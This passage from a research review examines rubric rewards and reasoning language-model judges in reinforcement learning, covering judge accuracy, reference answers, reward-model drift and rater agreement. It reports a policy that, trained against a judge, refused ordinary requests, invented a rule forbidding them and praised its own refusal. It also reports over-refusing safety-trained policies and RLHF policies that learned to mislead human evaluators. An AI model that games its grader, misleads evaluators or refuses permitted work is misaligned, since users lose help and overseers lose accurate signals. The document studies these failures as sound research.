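With thinking, Qwen3-4B gained 19 points on reasoning tasks but less than 2 on legal ones. Thinking lets a model check a calculation by redoing it, but it can't supply a statute the model never learned. Model size also matters, since the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50 percent on difficult chat and safety tasks even with thinking.

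Zhang and colleagues found the same division when they compared Qwen3 models with and without thinking on three benchmarks. Thinking helped most in mathematics and coding. It did little for safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes lowered accuracy on them. On factual recall, the two modes usually agreed. When thinking lowered accuracy, the judge had often broadened the evaluation to include irrelevant considerations. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges of images and text, likewise showed larger gains on verifiable reasoning than on open-ended tasks, and for small models than for large ones.

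Training a judge to reason similarly improves its scores more on verifiable answers than on people's preferences. Whitehouse and colleagues tested J1 on a benchmark called PPE, which takes the labels for one part from people's choices between chatbot replies and for the other from tests with verifiable answers. Training raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 65.7 to 72.9 percent on the verifiable part but only from 65.9 to 66.3 percent on people's choices. The much larger DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, reached 76.5 and 68.0 percent. The small gain on people's choices may partly reflect a ceiling below 100 percent, since people disagree about which reply is better.

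These figures compare a model before and after training, so they do not isolate the effect of writing out reasons. An experiment in *RM-R1* comes closer by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on the same set of about 9,000 examples in two ways, once with the explanations and once with the verdicts alone. Averaged over three benchmarks, the judge trained on explanations scored 79.2 percent and the other 76.6 percent. On the full training data, the RM-R1 model scored 81.2 percent, against 77.4 percent for a judge trained on verdicts alone, but that comparison also changes the training method from imitation to reinforcement learning.

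A judge that writes out its reasons can be less accurate than a scalar reward model. Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-GRM, which writes out its reasons, with a scalar model. Both have 27 billion parameters and learned from 237,000 preference pairs. DeepSeek-GRM did better on the benchmarks RewardBench (86.0 percent against 81.7) and RMB (69.0 against 57.9). The scalar model did better on both parts of a third benchmark, PPE, which test agreement with people's choices (68.3 against 64.7) and with verifiable answers (66.7 against 59.8). Even with 32 samples and a guided vote, DeepSeek-GRM reached only 67.2 and 63.2 on those two parts.

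The larger J1 judge was right on 72.9 percent of the verifiable PPE pairs with a single attempt and 73.7 percent with a majority vote of 32 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 72.9 percent chance of being right on every pair, the majority would have been right more than 99 percent of the time. On most of the pairs it got wrong, the judge therefore made the same mistake in most of its attempts, so more votes could not correct it.

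Accuracy on fixed pairs has some practical value. Huang and colleagues used ten judges to pick the best of four answers that Qwen3-4B had written to questions from two other legal benchmarks. The judges' ranking on LegalRewardBench almost exactly matched their ranking by the quality of the answers they picked. The best judge's picks raised the average score from 51.0 to 54.3. Picking from four answers is a much easier test for a judge than training a policy to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

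### Answers that looked right to people

Ziegler and colleagues' raters favored summaries with copied sentences, and Bai and colleagues' workers often preferred replies with broken links. Both groups could see a sign of quality at a glance, but checking the quality itself would have taken longer.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined the consequences in question answering and programming, where researchers could check the policy's work independently of its evaluators. Training on an imperfect reward led the policy to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when it was wrong. The researchers then replaced that reward with a perfect one, given only for a correct answer to a question or a program that passed every unit test. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. In question answering, the perfect reward did nothing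 to improve the explanations, which were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure.

The second experiment matters for rubric rewards because it separates whether an answer is correct from whether it seems correct. Exact-answer rewards remove the incentive to persuade a grader, but they leave people poorly able to recognize a correct answer. A developer who wants correct answers that people can recognize as correct also needs to reward the explanation, which requires a judge to assess it.

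A reasoning judge can also favor a reply for its appearance, and its written reasons are not enough to tell whether it has. In one example from *RM-R1*, two replies describe the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The first only lists eleven symptoms, and the second explains a shorter list. A judge trained without distillation preferred the first because it was relevant, comprehensive and well organized. The RM-R1 model gave accuracy the largest weight in its rubric, 40 percent, and chose the second. One reason it gave was that the first reply included atypical symptoms, such as loss of vision. But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause loss of sight, so part of the model's justification was doubtful even though its criteria were better and its choice matched the label.

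### What criteria and reference answers add

Jayarao and colleagues also tested whether a rubric designed for the type of task, or a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could make up for a judge's lack of thinking. On reasoning tasks, Qwen3-4B scored 77.1 percent with neither aid nor thinking, 78.5 with a rubric, 85.7 with a reference answer and 96.1 with thinking alone. A general rubric for mathematics or code can include an instruction to check correctness, but the judge still has to do the checking. A reference answer gives the judge a result to compare with, though Sonnet's mistakes limit how much it can help.

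Safety was the exception, where the rubric brought the same judge to 95.3 percent, against 90.0 with a reference answer and 87.7 with thinking. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the nature of the task. Whether a refusal is appropriate depends on a policy somebody has chosen, which a judge can't derive by thinking harder. The rubrics spelled out that policy, including when a refusal goes too far.

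On legal questions, a reference answer helped the judges by far the most. The table gives Huang and colleagues' results for five judges under three conditions: seeing only the question and the two answers, writing a rubric before judging, or receiving a reference answer.

| Judge | No aid (%) | Own rubric (%) | Reference answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 88.7 |
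| Kimi K2.5 | 80.7 | 71.8 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8 | 78.2 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 75.9 | 79.3 |

Reference answers raised every judge's score by 3 to 8 points. Rubrics that the judges wrote themselves made little difference, except for Kimi K2.5, whose score fell by almost 9 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that these rubrics stayed generic, with criteria such as clarity and completeness, and missed the specific legal issues. Reinforcement learning on 39,000 legal pairs raised Qwen3-8B's score from 75.7 to 79.0 percent, while showing it the reference answer instead raised its score to 82.3 percent.

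The reference effect should be discounted somewhat, because legal annotators wrote the benchmark's rubrics partly from the reference answers, and the rubrics guided the labels. A judge with the reference therefore saw part of the standard that decided which answer counted as better. The benefit also depended on the task. For predicting sentences and other decisions, the reference raised Claude Opus 4.7 from 87.5 to 96.1 percent. For drafting legal documents, it raised Claude from 82.7 to 85.5 but lowered GPT-4o from 68.5 to 65.3 and Kimi K2.5 from 71.8 to 66.5. There are many ways to write a good defense pleading, and some judges may have marked a draft down for departing from the one they were shown.

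Liu and colleagues had found a similar problem with criteria that models write themselves. When GPT-4o wrote its own principles, its accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 76.1 to 75.9 percent. When they kept only the principles that had led to correct scores, it rose to 77.8. The smaller Gemma-2-27B improved from 59.1 to 64.0 percent with its own principles and to 68.0 with the filtered ones. Good criteria help, but the filter required knowing which answer was better, and a judge scoring a new question doesn't have that information.

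*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tests these aids most directly. It uses 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Two fairly cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered them at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Lin added an empty answer sheet and a sheet with the official answers. The same six model configurations then each graded all eight sheets three times, for a total of 3,456 grades.

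When judges had the full rubric, which in this study includes the official answer where one exists, more reasoning effort barely changed their scores. More effort by GPT-5.6 Luna as a writer raised its marks by 0.143 of the maximum, but more effort by a judge changed the marks it gave by at most 0.006. Differences between answers accounted for 95.6 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between judges for 0.2 percent. The empty sheet always received zero, and the official answers averaged 0.990. Lin also tried more capable judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which gave nearly the same scores.

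Lin then removed parts of the rubric on 12 of the questions and measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers. A value of 1 means the judges are interchangeable. Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and effectively unchanged, at 0.888, without the criteria and scoring levels. It fell to 0.628 when Lin removed the official answer too.

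Without the official answer, scores also rose by an average of 0.074 of full marks, so the judges were giving credit they had withheld when they could see it. This closely resembles the early raters' error. The effect depended on whether a judge could work out the answer. Scores for one mathematics question and one civics question still separated the six writers as widely as before, but on questions that could only be checked against the official answer, the spread fell to about a third of its earlier size. Extra reasoning now helped a little: GPT-5.6 Luna's grades differed from the full-rubric consensus by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort, a reduction of about a fifth.

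The study's title credits the rubric with results that came mostly from the answer key. The study is also small. The test without criteria or key used one grading pass per judge, and three of the 12 questions had no official answer. No human graders marked the answers, so the reliability figures measure agreement among models, which can make the same mistake. Lin trained no model on the grades, so the study does not test whether a policy would learn to produce answers that the judges wrongly accept. Essays received nearly identical marks under every condition, and without human graders Lin could not tell whether the essays were equally good or the judges could not distinguish them.

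Criteria may still help when the reference is only one of many good answers. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment, training with rubrics written from reference answers produced a better policy than training with direct comparison to the references. A long medical answer can differ from the reference in many harmless ways, and a rubric shows the judge which differences matter.

### Correct answers reached by unsound steps

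Checking a final answer against a key does not test the reasoning behind it. Suppose a policy makes an error halfway through a mathematics problem, then abruptly states the right number because it has seen the problem before. A program that compares only the number with the key will correctly find a match and give full reward, which encourages solutions that look sound but contain faulty reasoning.

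Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found many such solutions when people checked models' work. They call sudden jumps to a correct result without a valid derivation "Miracle Steps". Their probing experiments linked these jumps to recalled answers, including answers memorized during the initial training on text. Their reward model assesses the entire solution against a rubric written for that problem and penalizes logical flaws. The survey of rubrics by Chen and colleagues classes this as a process-level rubric, whereas an output-level rubric assesses only the final response.

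Training with this reward beat training on final answers alone on four mathematics benchmarks. On AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems, the team counted a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts was correct and passed verification. The share of problems solved rose from 26.7 to 62.6 percent, and Miracle Steps became 71 percent less common. The improvement on a typical single attempt could be much smaller, because one success in 1,024 attempts was enough for a problem to count as solved.

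Lin found that removing the criteria did no harm when judges graded a fixed set of exam answers, but this result does not fully extend to training. A policy rewarded only for the final number has no reason to avoid an unsound shortcut to it. Criteria that check each step can penalise such shortcuts, which the official answer cannot do. However, checking the steps makes the reward depend on a model's judgement, whereas a program could check the final number exactly. The judge can miss a flaw in a fluent derivation or reject a valid one that the rubric's writer did not anticipate.

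### When to expect the old error again

For tasks with a trusted reference answer, the tendency of early human-feedback training to reward convincing but wrong results should largely disappear. The judge only has to compare an answer with the reference, which is easier than working out what is right, and Lin's cheap judges did this about as well as expensive ones. Spending money on correct references will probably help more than spending it on longer thinking. A wrong reference will still mislead every judge that relies on it, and matching the reference doesn't show how the policy arrived at its answer. Where the reasoning matters, as in mathematics or medicine, the rubric also needs criteria for the steps.

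When a task has no trusted answer, a reasoning judge's accuracy depends largely on whether it can work out the answer itself. It often can in mathematics and code, where thinking brings the largest gains, so a capable reasoning judge should catch many errors there that a hurried rater would miss. On questions of fact, the limit seen in early human-feedback training is likely to return. Unless the rubric states how many electors choose the American president, a reasoning judge that has not learned the number could prefer the fluent but wrong explanation, just as Bai and colleagues' reward models did.

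Some tasks, such as deciding when to refuse a request or which essay is better, have no correct answer. Written criteria work well for refusals because they state the policy the judge should apply. Neither Lin's essays nor the small gains on people's choices in PPE give much reason to think that longer reasoning solves the problem of judging prose quality. All these accuracy figures also come from answers that nobody had optimized against the judge, whereas a model trained on the judge's scores will tend to produce more of whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

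## When a difference between the methods removes an old limit

Rubric rewards differ from early human-feedback rewards in several ways. It is tempting to conclude that they escape any old weakness that one of these differences seems to address, but that conclusion rests on four claims:

1. Policies trained with the old reward showed the weakness.
2. A particular feature of the old reward caused it.
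3. The new reward lacks that feature.
4. Nothing in the new reward causes the same weakness in another way.

Each claim needs its own evidence. To show that the weakness existed, researchers have to measure trained policies by something other than the training reward. To find its cause, they need an experiment that changes only one feature. Whether the new reward lacks that feature depends on how its developers built it, which a name like "rubric reward" may not reveal. The hardest part is ruling out other causes, which requires training a policy on the new reward for a long time and checking the results independently. People skip this step most often, perhaps because the absence of the old cause already seems like a satisfying explanation.

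In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, for example, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) first trained a policy on human ratings, and it refused every safe request in their test set. They traced this to the data, where only a third of the sets of rated answers to safe requests included a refusal marked as bad. As a result, the reward model scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers. After they added a badly rated refusal to every set, the next policy no longer refused everything. They apparently changed little else, so this is good evidence for the cause.

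In Mu and colleagues' new method, a language model grades answers against written rules, and the result is added directly to the reward. They conclude that this avoids the old problem of unnecessary refusals, because the method penalizes one whenever the policy produces it. A poor grader can still bring these refusals back. Graders of four sizes, from smallest to largest, got 44, 68, 75 and 94 percent of individual verdicts right, and policies trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests. Setting the rules' weights by hand instead of fitting them also led to more refusals.

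### What changed between the periods

Six features of the reward changed, though not in every system.

| Feature | Early human-feedback rewards | Rubric rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the standard comes from | Learned from people's choices | Stated in written criteria |
| What the standard covers | All prompts | Usually one prompt |
| What receives a verdict | The whole answer | Often each criterion separately |
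| Who or what checks | People, whose opinions a reward model imitates | A judge's opinion for some criteria, a program for others |
| Reasoning before the score | None | Written out by some judges |
| Size of the judge | 13 million to 52 billion parameters | Often a large general-purpose model, sometimes a small trained one |

Some rubrics fall between grading a whole answer and grading its parts. Chen and colleagues distinguish holistic rubrics, which give one overall judgement, analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions, and atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question.

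Old weaknesses could also get worse. Newer policies are more capable, which may help them find answers that a judge wrongly accepts, and longer training gives them more attempts.

Comparing a policy from 2020 with one from 2026 mixes the effects of all eight changes. If each change were either present or absent, there would be 256 combinations, and the comparison would cover only two. An improvement credited to the written criteria might come from a program, or a better judge might hide the harm done by longer training. The way improvement is measured also changed, because the early projects relied mainly on people to judge whether a policy had improved, while many newer ones rely on a language model.

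Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated some of these changes in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their reference judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. They then trained policies for up to 1,200 GRPO steps, using the smaller judges' scores as the reward, while the reference judge tracked the policies' quality on 1,000 separate prompts.

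The table shows how closely some of the judges agreed with the reference judge on fixed answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It also shows what happened when policies were trained on those judges' scores.

| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
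| 4 billion, long reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, long reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning not copied from the reference judge | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, short reasoning | 79.9 | Rose, then fell |

Larger judges without reasoning delayed the fall and raised the peak, but did not prevent the fall. Adding rubrics written by the reference judge did not prevent it either. Reasoning prevented the fall, but only when the judge had learned from the reference judge's own long reasoning. If an experiment had changed all of these factors at once, readers could easily have credited the rubrics.

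Agreement on fixed answers did not predict these results well. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics agreed with the reference judge more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet only the smaller judge produced policies whose scores kept rising. A benchmark like those used to compare reasoning judges therefore can't rule out that an old weakness will return in a different way.

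The scores rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. Liu and colleagues read the answers of one such policy and found that it refused ordinary requests, invented a rule forbidding them and praised its own refusal. The reference judge gave these answers high scores too. Anyone who stopped at step 500, or looked only at the scores, could have wrongly concluded that reasoning judges had removed the old weakness.

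In the experiment, the judge with rubrics still gave each answer one overall score, and no program checked any criterion. The results therefore provide little evidence about judging each criterion separately or checking criteria with a program.

### When the reward falls behind the policy

In early human-feedback training, the reward model's scores became less reliable as the policy changed, because the policy's answers grew less like those the reward model had learned from. Anthropic's team therefore kept collecting new comparisons.

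More of the old data may not help, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Suppose each example improves an explanation up to the third, and each one after that makes it worse. The starting policy includes three or fewer in 99% of its answers. A reward model that can learn only a straight-line relationship will learn that more examples are better, because that fits nearly all its data. A million more answers from the same policy would not change the line. Training then pushes the policy toward six examples, then seven, where the line is badly wrong.

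A more flexible reward model could have learned the curve from the remaining 1 percent of answers, given enough of them. The failure therefore occurs only when the answers change and the reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly. Statisticians call this combination covariate shift under model misspecification. The paper concludes that even unlimited comparisons and training may not lead to the best policy.

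*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also provides experimental support for this cause. During PPO, a policy whose reward model was continually adapted to its current answers learned faster and did better on a separate evaluation set than one trained with a fixed reward model.

If a developer only prompts a judge and doesn't train it, there is no reward-model data to become outdated. But many reasoning judges are trained, including RM-R1, J1 and DeepSeek-GRM, which all learned from labeled answers. Liu and colleagues also trained their judges on labeled answers, which came from models other than the policies the judges later graded. Skipping this training can weaken the results. When Liu and colleagues used a Qwen3 model without it as the reasoning judge, the policies improved very little.

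A fixed rubric can also become less useful as the policy improves. Viswanathan and colleagues based their checklists on the failures of four smaller models, and a policy that no longer fails in those ways may make mistakes the checklists don't cover. Also, once every answer in a group meets a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to each score and no longer affects the advantages. Chen and colleagues call this rubric saturation, and some of the methods they survey replace saturated criteria during training.

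Saturation can do harm because GRPO's normalization magnifies whatever differences in reward remain. A criterion that every answer meets does not push the policy in any direction. But if the judge wrongly credits one of several equally good answers with an optional detail, that mistake can move the policy as strongly as a real difference on an essential fact would.

Prompted judges with rubrics therefore remove the original cause of the old limit, but they don't guarantee that the reward stays reliable as the policy changes. They do make the reward easier to repair. Updating a reward model can take thousands of new comparisons, whereas a developer can add a criterion to a rubric in minutes once somebody has noticed what is missing.

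The advantage is clearest when the developer's guidelines change. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes the grader as a fixed language model that can adapt to new rules. Mu and colleagues report that a policy trained with outdated safety data refused too many safe requests and adding the rule-based reward reduced those refusals.

### Systems with features of both periods

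Several systems combine written standards with models trained on labels, so they don't belong clearly to one period. This makes it harder to tell whether a new reward lacks an old feature.

Sparrow, a dialogue system from the AI company DeepMind, had 23 general rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) asked people to provoke the system into breaking one rule at a time and then record whether it had. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to predict these verdicts. Sparrow's training reward combined this model's average score over the rules with a score from a reward model trained on choices between whole replies. Programs added rewards for valid and concise replies.

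Sparrow's rules were explicit, but the model learned to apply them from examples. In conversations designed to make it break a particular rule, it did so only 8 percent of the time. It remained weak on some rules, including those against medical advice and stereotypes, which Glaese and colleagues thought was partly because they had collected less data for them. They kept collecting judgements on each improved version of the system, much as other human-feedback projects did.

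In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced people's judgements of harm with a model's. They wrote roughly ten general principles, and the model chose which of two replies better satisfied one of them, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. They then fitted an ordinary reward model to these choices and to people's choices about helpfulness. The principles and the reasoning influenced the model's choices, but the policy still trained on a single learned score for the whole reply.

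OpenAI's rule-based rewards apply the written rules during training itself. The rules depend on whether the policy should refuse, decline gently or comply. A prompted grader estimates the probability that statements such as "Response contains a short apology" are true, without reasoning first. A formula with about 20 weights turns these estimates into a score, and the system adds it to the score from a reward model fitted to human judgements of helpfulness. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to synthetic rankings and found that about 300 prompts per category were enough.

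By 2026, some systems wrote a new rubric for every prompt but learned how to do so from pairwise comparisons. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Rubric-ARM. One model writes the rubric, and another explains how two answers fare on each criterion and picks the better one. Training alternates between the two models and rewards each when the final choice matches the labeled preference. Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 percent on judging benchmarks, compared with 58.9 percent for the same 8-billion-parameter model prompted to do both jobs.

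Xu and colleagues criticize fixed, prompted models for not adapting to the preferences in a particular domain. The objection is fair, but adapting a model to those preferences also makes the reward depend on the comparisons used to record them.

*RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) scores each answer separately. It replaces the usual 1 or 0 for each criterion with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". A 90 percent probability of "true" gives a score of 0.8, and a 60 percent probability gives 0.2. These finer scores break many ties. In the paper's tests, two commercial models prompted to write and apply rubrics averaged 71.3 percent when comparing answers directly but only 42.1 percent when scoring them separately, and ties probably explain much of the drop.

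| System | Written standard | What receives a verdict in training | Reasoning before the score | Judge size (parameters) | What the developers fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | General rules | Each rule, plus the whole reply | No | 70 billion | Rule and preference models, to people's judgements |
| Constitutional AI | General principles | The whole reply | Only when labeling, in some runs | Up to 52 billion | Reward model, to a model's and people's choices |
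| Rule-based rewards | Rules for each type of request | Each statement, plus the whole reply | No | Comparable to GPT-4 | Weights, to synthetic rankings; helpfulness model, to people's choices |
| Rubric-ARM | Rubric for each prompt | The better of two answers | Yes | 8 billion | Rubric writer and judge, to preference pairs |
| Rubric-ARROW | Rubric for each prompt | Each criterion | Yes | 8 billion | Rubric writer and judge, to preference pairs |

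Of the five systems, only Sparrow used programs as part of its reward. All five have a written standard, but outdated data could still affect them because each has a part fitted to data. The rules in OpenAI's system are the least vulnerable because only their weights are fitted, but the helpfulness model used with them has the same weakness as InstructGPT's reward model. Rubric-ARM can write criteria for a prompt that nobody has labeled, but it learned which criteria matter from comparisons of answers written by other models.

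## Disagreement between raters

Preference labels come from people who often disagree, whether the labels train a scalar reward model or a model that writes rubrics. Some disagreements are mistakes, as when a rater overlooks a wrong number and would choose differently on a second look. Others come from different readings of the same standard. One rater may call a summary accurate if every statement in it is true, while another also expects it not to mislead by omission. Raters can also agree on what a standard means but value different things, such as brevity or thoroughness.

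A written criterion can reduce careless mistakes by specifying what raters should check. If its wording is specific enough, it can also reduce differences in interpretation. It can't resolve differences in values, because its writer chooses which values to favor.

### How often early raters agreed

The early projects reported how often two people chose the same answer in a pairwise comparison, where random choices would match half the time. The last column of the table estimates how reliable each rater would have to be to produce that agreement.

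| Project | Who was compared | Agreement (%) | Implied share of choices that match the majority view (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with researchers | 77 | 87 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73 | 84 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who supplied training data | 72.6 | 84 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | A separate group of raters | 77.3 | 87 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 63 | 75 |

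The estimate assumes that every comparison has a majority view and that each rater independently sides with it with probability p. Two raters agree if both side with the majority or both go against it, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

Setting agreement to 0.73 gives p = 0.84, so a reward model that always picked the majority's answer would match only 84 percent of individual choices. Asking more people would help, since the majority among three such raters would match the wider majority 93 percent of the time. The estimate for Bai and colleagues also assumes that researchers and workers were equally reliable. If researchers sided with the majority 84 percent of the time, workers did so only 69 percent of the time.

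These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that raters differ only through independent slips. Agreement would also be 73 percent if nobody ever slipped but 16 percent of raters held the opposite standard from the rest. In that case, adding raters would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't resolve it. Agreement would also be 73 percent if 46 percent of pairs had an obvious winner and raters chose at random on the others. A developer can't tell from the agreement rate alone which of these is happening.

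### What splitting a judgement does

A rubric divides one large judgement into several small ones, which reduces the effect of errors if the errors are independent. Suppose an answer meets all ten criteria of an equally weighted rubric, and a judge wrongly rejects each criterion 10 percent of the time. A single verdict with this error rate has a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3. The average of ten independent verdicts has a standard deviation of 0.3 / √10, or about 0.095.

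Errors on one answer are unlikely to be fully independent, because a rater who likes the answer overall may be generous on every criterion. Researchers in education call this a halo effect. If any two of the n errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the score becomes

0.3 × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ).

If a score averages ten criteria whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, its standard deviation is about 0.22, only about a quarter lower than that of a single overall judgement. Using a hundred criteria would lower it only to 0.21.

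A shared bias doesn't average out. The answer in this example deserves a score of 1 but receives 0.9 on average, however many criteria the rubric has. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so it would remove this loss if it were the same for every answer in the group. It can't remove a bias that favors some answers over others. Suppose two answers each meet five of ten criteria, and the judge always recognizes those five. The judge wrongly credits each unmet criterion 10 percent of the time if the answer sounds hesitant, but 30 percent of the time if it sounds confident. The expected scores are 0.55 and 0.65. Adding criteria in the same proportions leaves this gap unchanged. If the errors are independent, it also reduces the scatter in the scores, so the judge favors the confident answer more consistently.

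### Agreement on single criteria

OpenAI released physicians' verdicts on answers to HealthBench questions, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyzes 60,896 of them. The 186 physicians decided whether answers met criteria from a set of 34, usually with two physicians per case. They disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. They disagreed least on criteria about hedging (19.2 percent) and most on criteria about asking for missing context (30.0 percent).

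The physicians' individual verdicts were not clearly more consistent than the early raters' choices, although their 77.5 percent agreement is slightly higher than most of the early figures. The physicians marked criteria as met 77 percent of the time, and two people giving random verdicts at that rate would agree about 65 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1. On these figures, the physicians' kappa is roughly 0.36, whereas 73 percent agreement on pairwise comparisons gives 0.46. The raters and questions differ too much for a close comparison. The 34 criteria also recur across many conversations, so criteria written for a single prompt might produce better agreement.

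Criteria written for particular questions can still produce very uneven agreement. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) examined 631 answers by German students in economics and medicine, which two to five trained raters had graded. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that sets chance agreement to 0 and perfect agreement to 1. Alpha for single criteria ranged from about 0 to 1. In a question about a toddler's ear infection, it was above 0.7 for most criteria on whether the student had named a particular complication, but only 0.12 for the criterion on whether the student had identified the most likely diagnosis.

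For an economics question about nudging people to save energy, raters judged whether each answer reached a clear conclusion. Alpha was 0.035, and all the raters agreed on only 29 percent of answers. Baumartz and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to one rater and suggest that the raters may have understood "conclusion" differently. The raters had already received training, graded trial answers and discussed the results, but this was not enough to make them interpret the yes-or-no criterion the same way.

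Raters agreed more on total scores. Alpha for the average over all criteria was between 0.57 and 0.75 on the eight questions, higher than for about two-thirds of the single criteria. Some disagreements evidently cancelled out in the average, as expected from the calculation for ten criteria. Blank or unserious answers probably also raised alpha, because raters gave the lowest value on every criterion when they judged that a student had not engaged with the task.

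High raw agreement can be misleading when nearly every answer meets a criterion. *Autorubric* (2026) compared a model judge's verdicts on chemistry answers with reference labels. For criteria that nearly all the answers met, accuracy was high but kappa was close to 0, because a judge could be right most of the time by always answering "met" (93 percent of the time on one criterion). Kappa was above 0.76 for most criteria that asked whether a student had found a specific error in a flawed answer. In training, a judge that always answered "met" on a criterion would give GRPO no training signal from it.

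Model judges also disagree more on vaguely worded criteria. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026), two models scored answers to 13 research questions. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.81 for how well an answer connected findings from different papers, a criterion the rubric defined in countable terms. It was 0.04 for how well the answer was grounded in its sources, partly because one judge gave almost every answer close to 10 out of 10. The sample is small, and the criteria also differed in ways other than how countable they were.

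The people who write a rubric may know things they have not written down. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) describes criteria that researchers developed with community members in workshops. A coauthor who had not worked with the participants then applied the rubrics, and agreement with the other annotator varied widely and was lowest on images of a guide cane. The coauthor took one criterion to forbid any embellishment, whereas the rubric's designers remembered how participants had applied their standards. A model judge given only the rubric would lack that knowledge too.

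Adding context and examples to a rubric can bring a model's ratings closer to those of human raters. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, added context and three sample essays to a rubric for student essays. GPT-4o's rank agreement with human raters on the quality of ideas in one set of essays rose from 0.474 to 0.552. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model did not improve on that criterion and agreed less with the human raters on three others. Human raters also need continuing guidance. In *Exposía* (2026), which studies the grading of students' research proposals on 36 criteria, one group of instructors attended weekly calibration sessions and discussed difficult cases throughout the semester.

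### Comparing and scoring the same legal work

High agreement does not guarantee that a rubric measures the intended quality. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench*, using 30 tasks from American commercial law, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. The legal AI company Harvey supplied the tasks, each with a rubric that legal experts had written and reviewed. The team recruited 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience.

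Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three intended levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. Its instructions specified how each level should differ on six criteria, including precision, completeness and the handling of ambiguity. For each task, a lawyer either scored one answer from each level with the rubric or compared the three answers in pairs. The intended order of the answers did not depend on either method. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise comparisons.

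| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling judgements for each task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgements favoring the higher level (ties count as half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Individual comparisons were not very reliable. Two lawyers judging the same pair of levels, usually from different sample answers, favored the same level only 55.3 percent of the time. The formula used for the early raters predicts 55.7 percent if each lawyer independently favors the higher level 66.9 percent of the time, so the lawyers' errors behaved much as if they were independent. Each pair of levels received about 17 judgements per task, and the majority of 17 independent judges with that success rate would favor the higher level about 93 percent of the time. The pooled comparisons put the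 levels in the intended order in 83 to 97 percent of tasks, depending on the pair.

Pooling the lawyers' rubric scores helped little, and the averages put two levels in the intended order in only 53 to 60 percent of tasks. Yet the lawyers could apply the rubrics with some consistency. On the few answers that more than one lawyer scored, agreement between rubric scores was moderate, at 0.442 on a reliability scale where 1 is perfect. Yang and colleagues explain that adding more lawyers brings the average closer to the score the rubric tends to produce, which may be wrong.

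Most criteria did not distinguish between the levels. When the team compared answers from different levels on a single criterion, the two answers received equal points about three-quarters of the time. When the points differed, the higher-level answer received more points only slightly more often than the lower-level one. For example, excellent answers received more points than good ones in 13.3 percent of comparisons and fewer in 11.1 percent.

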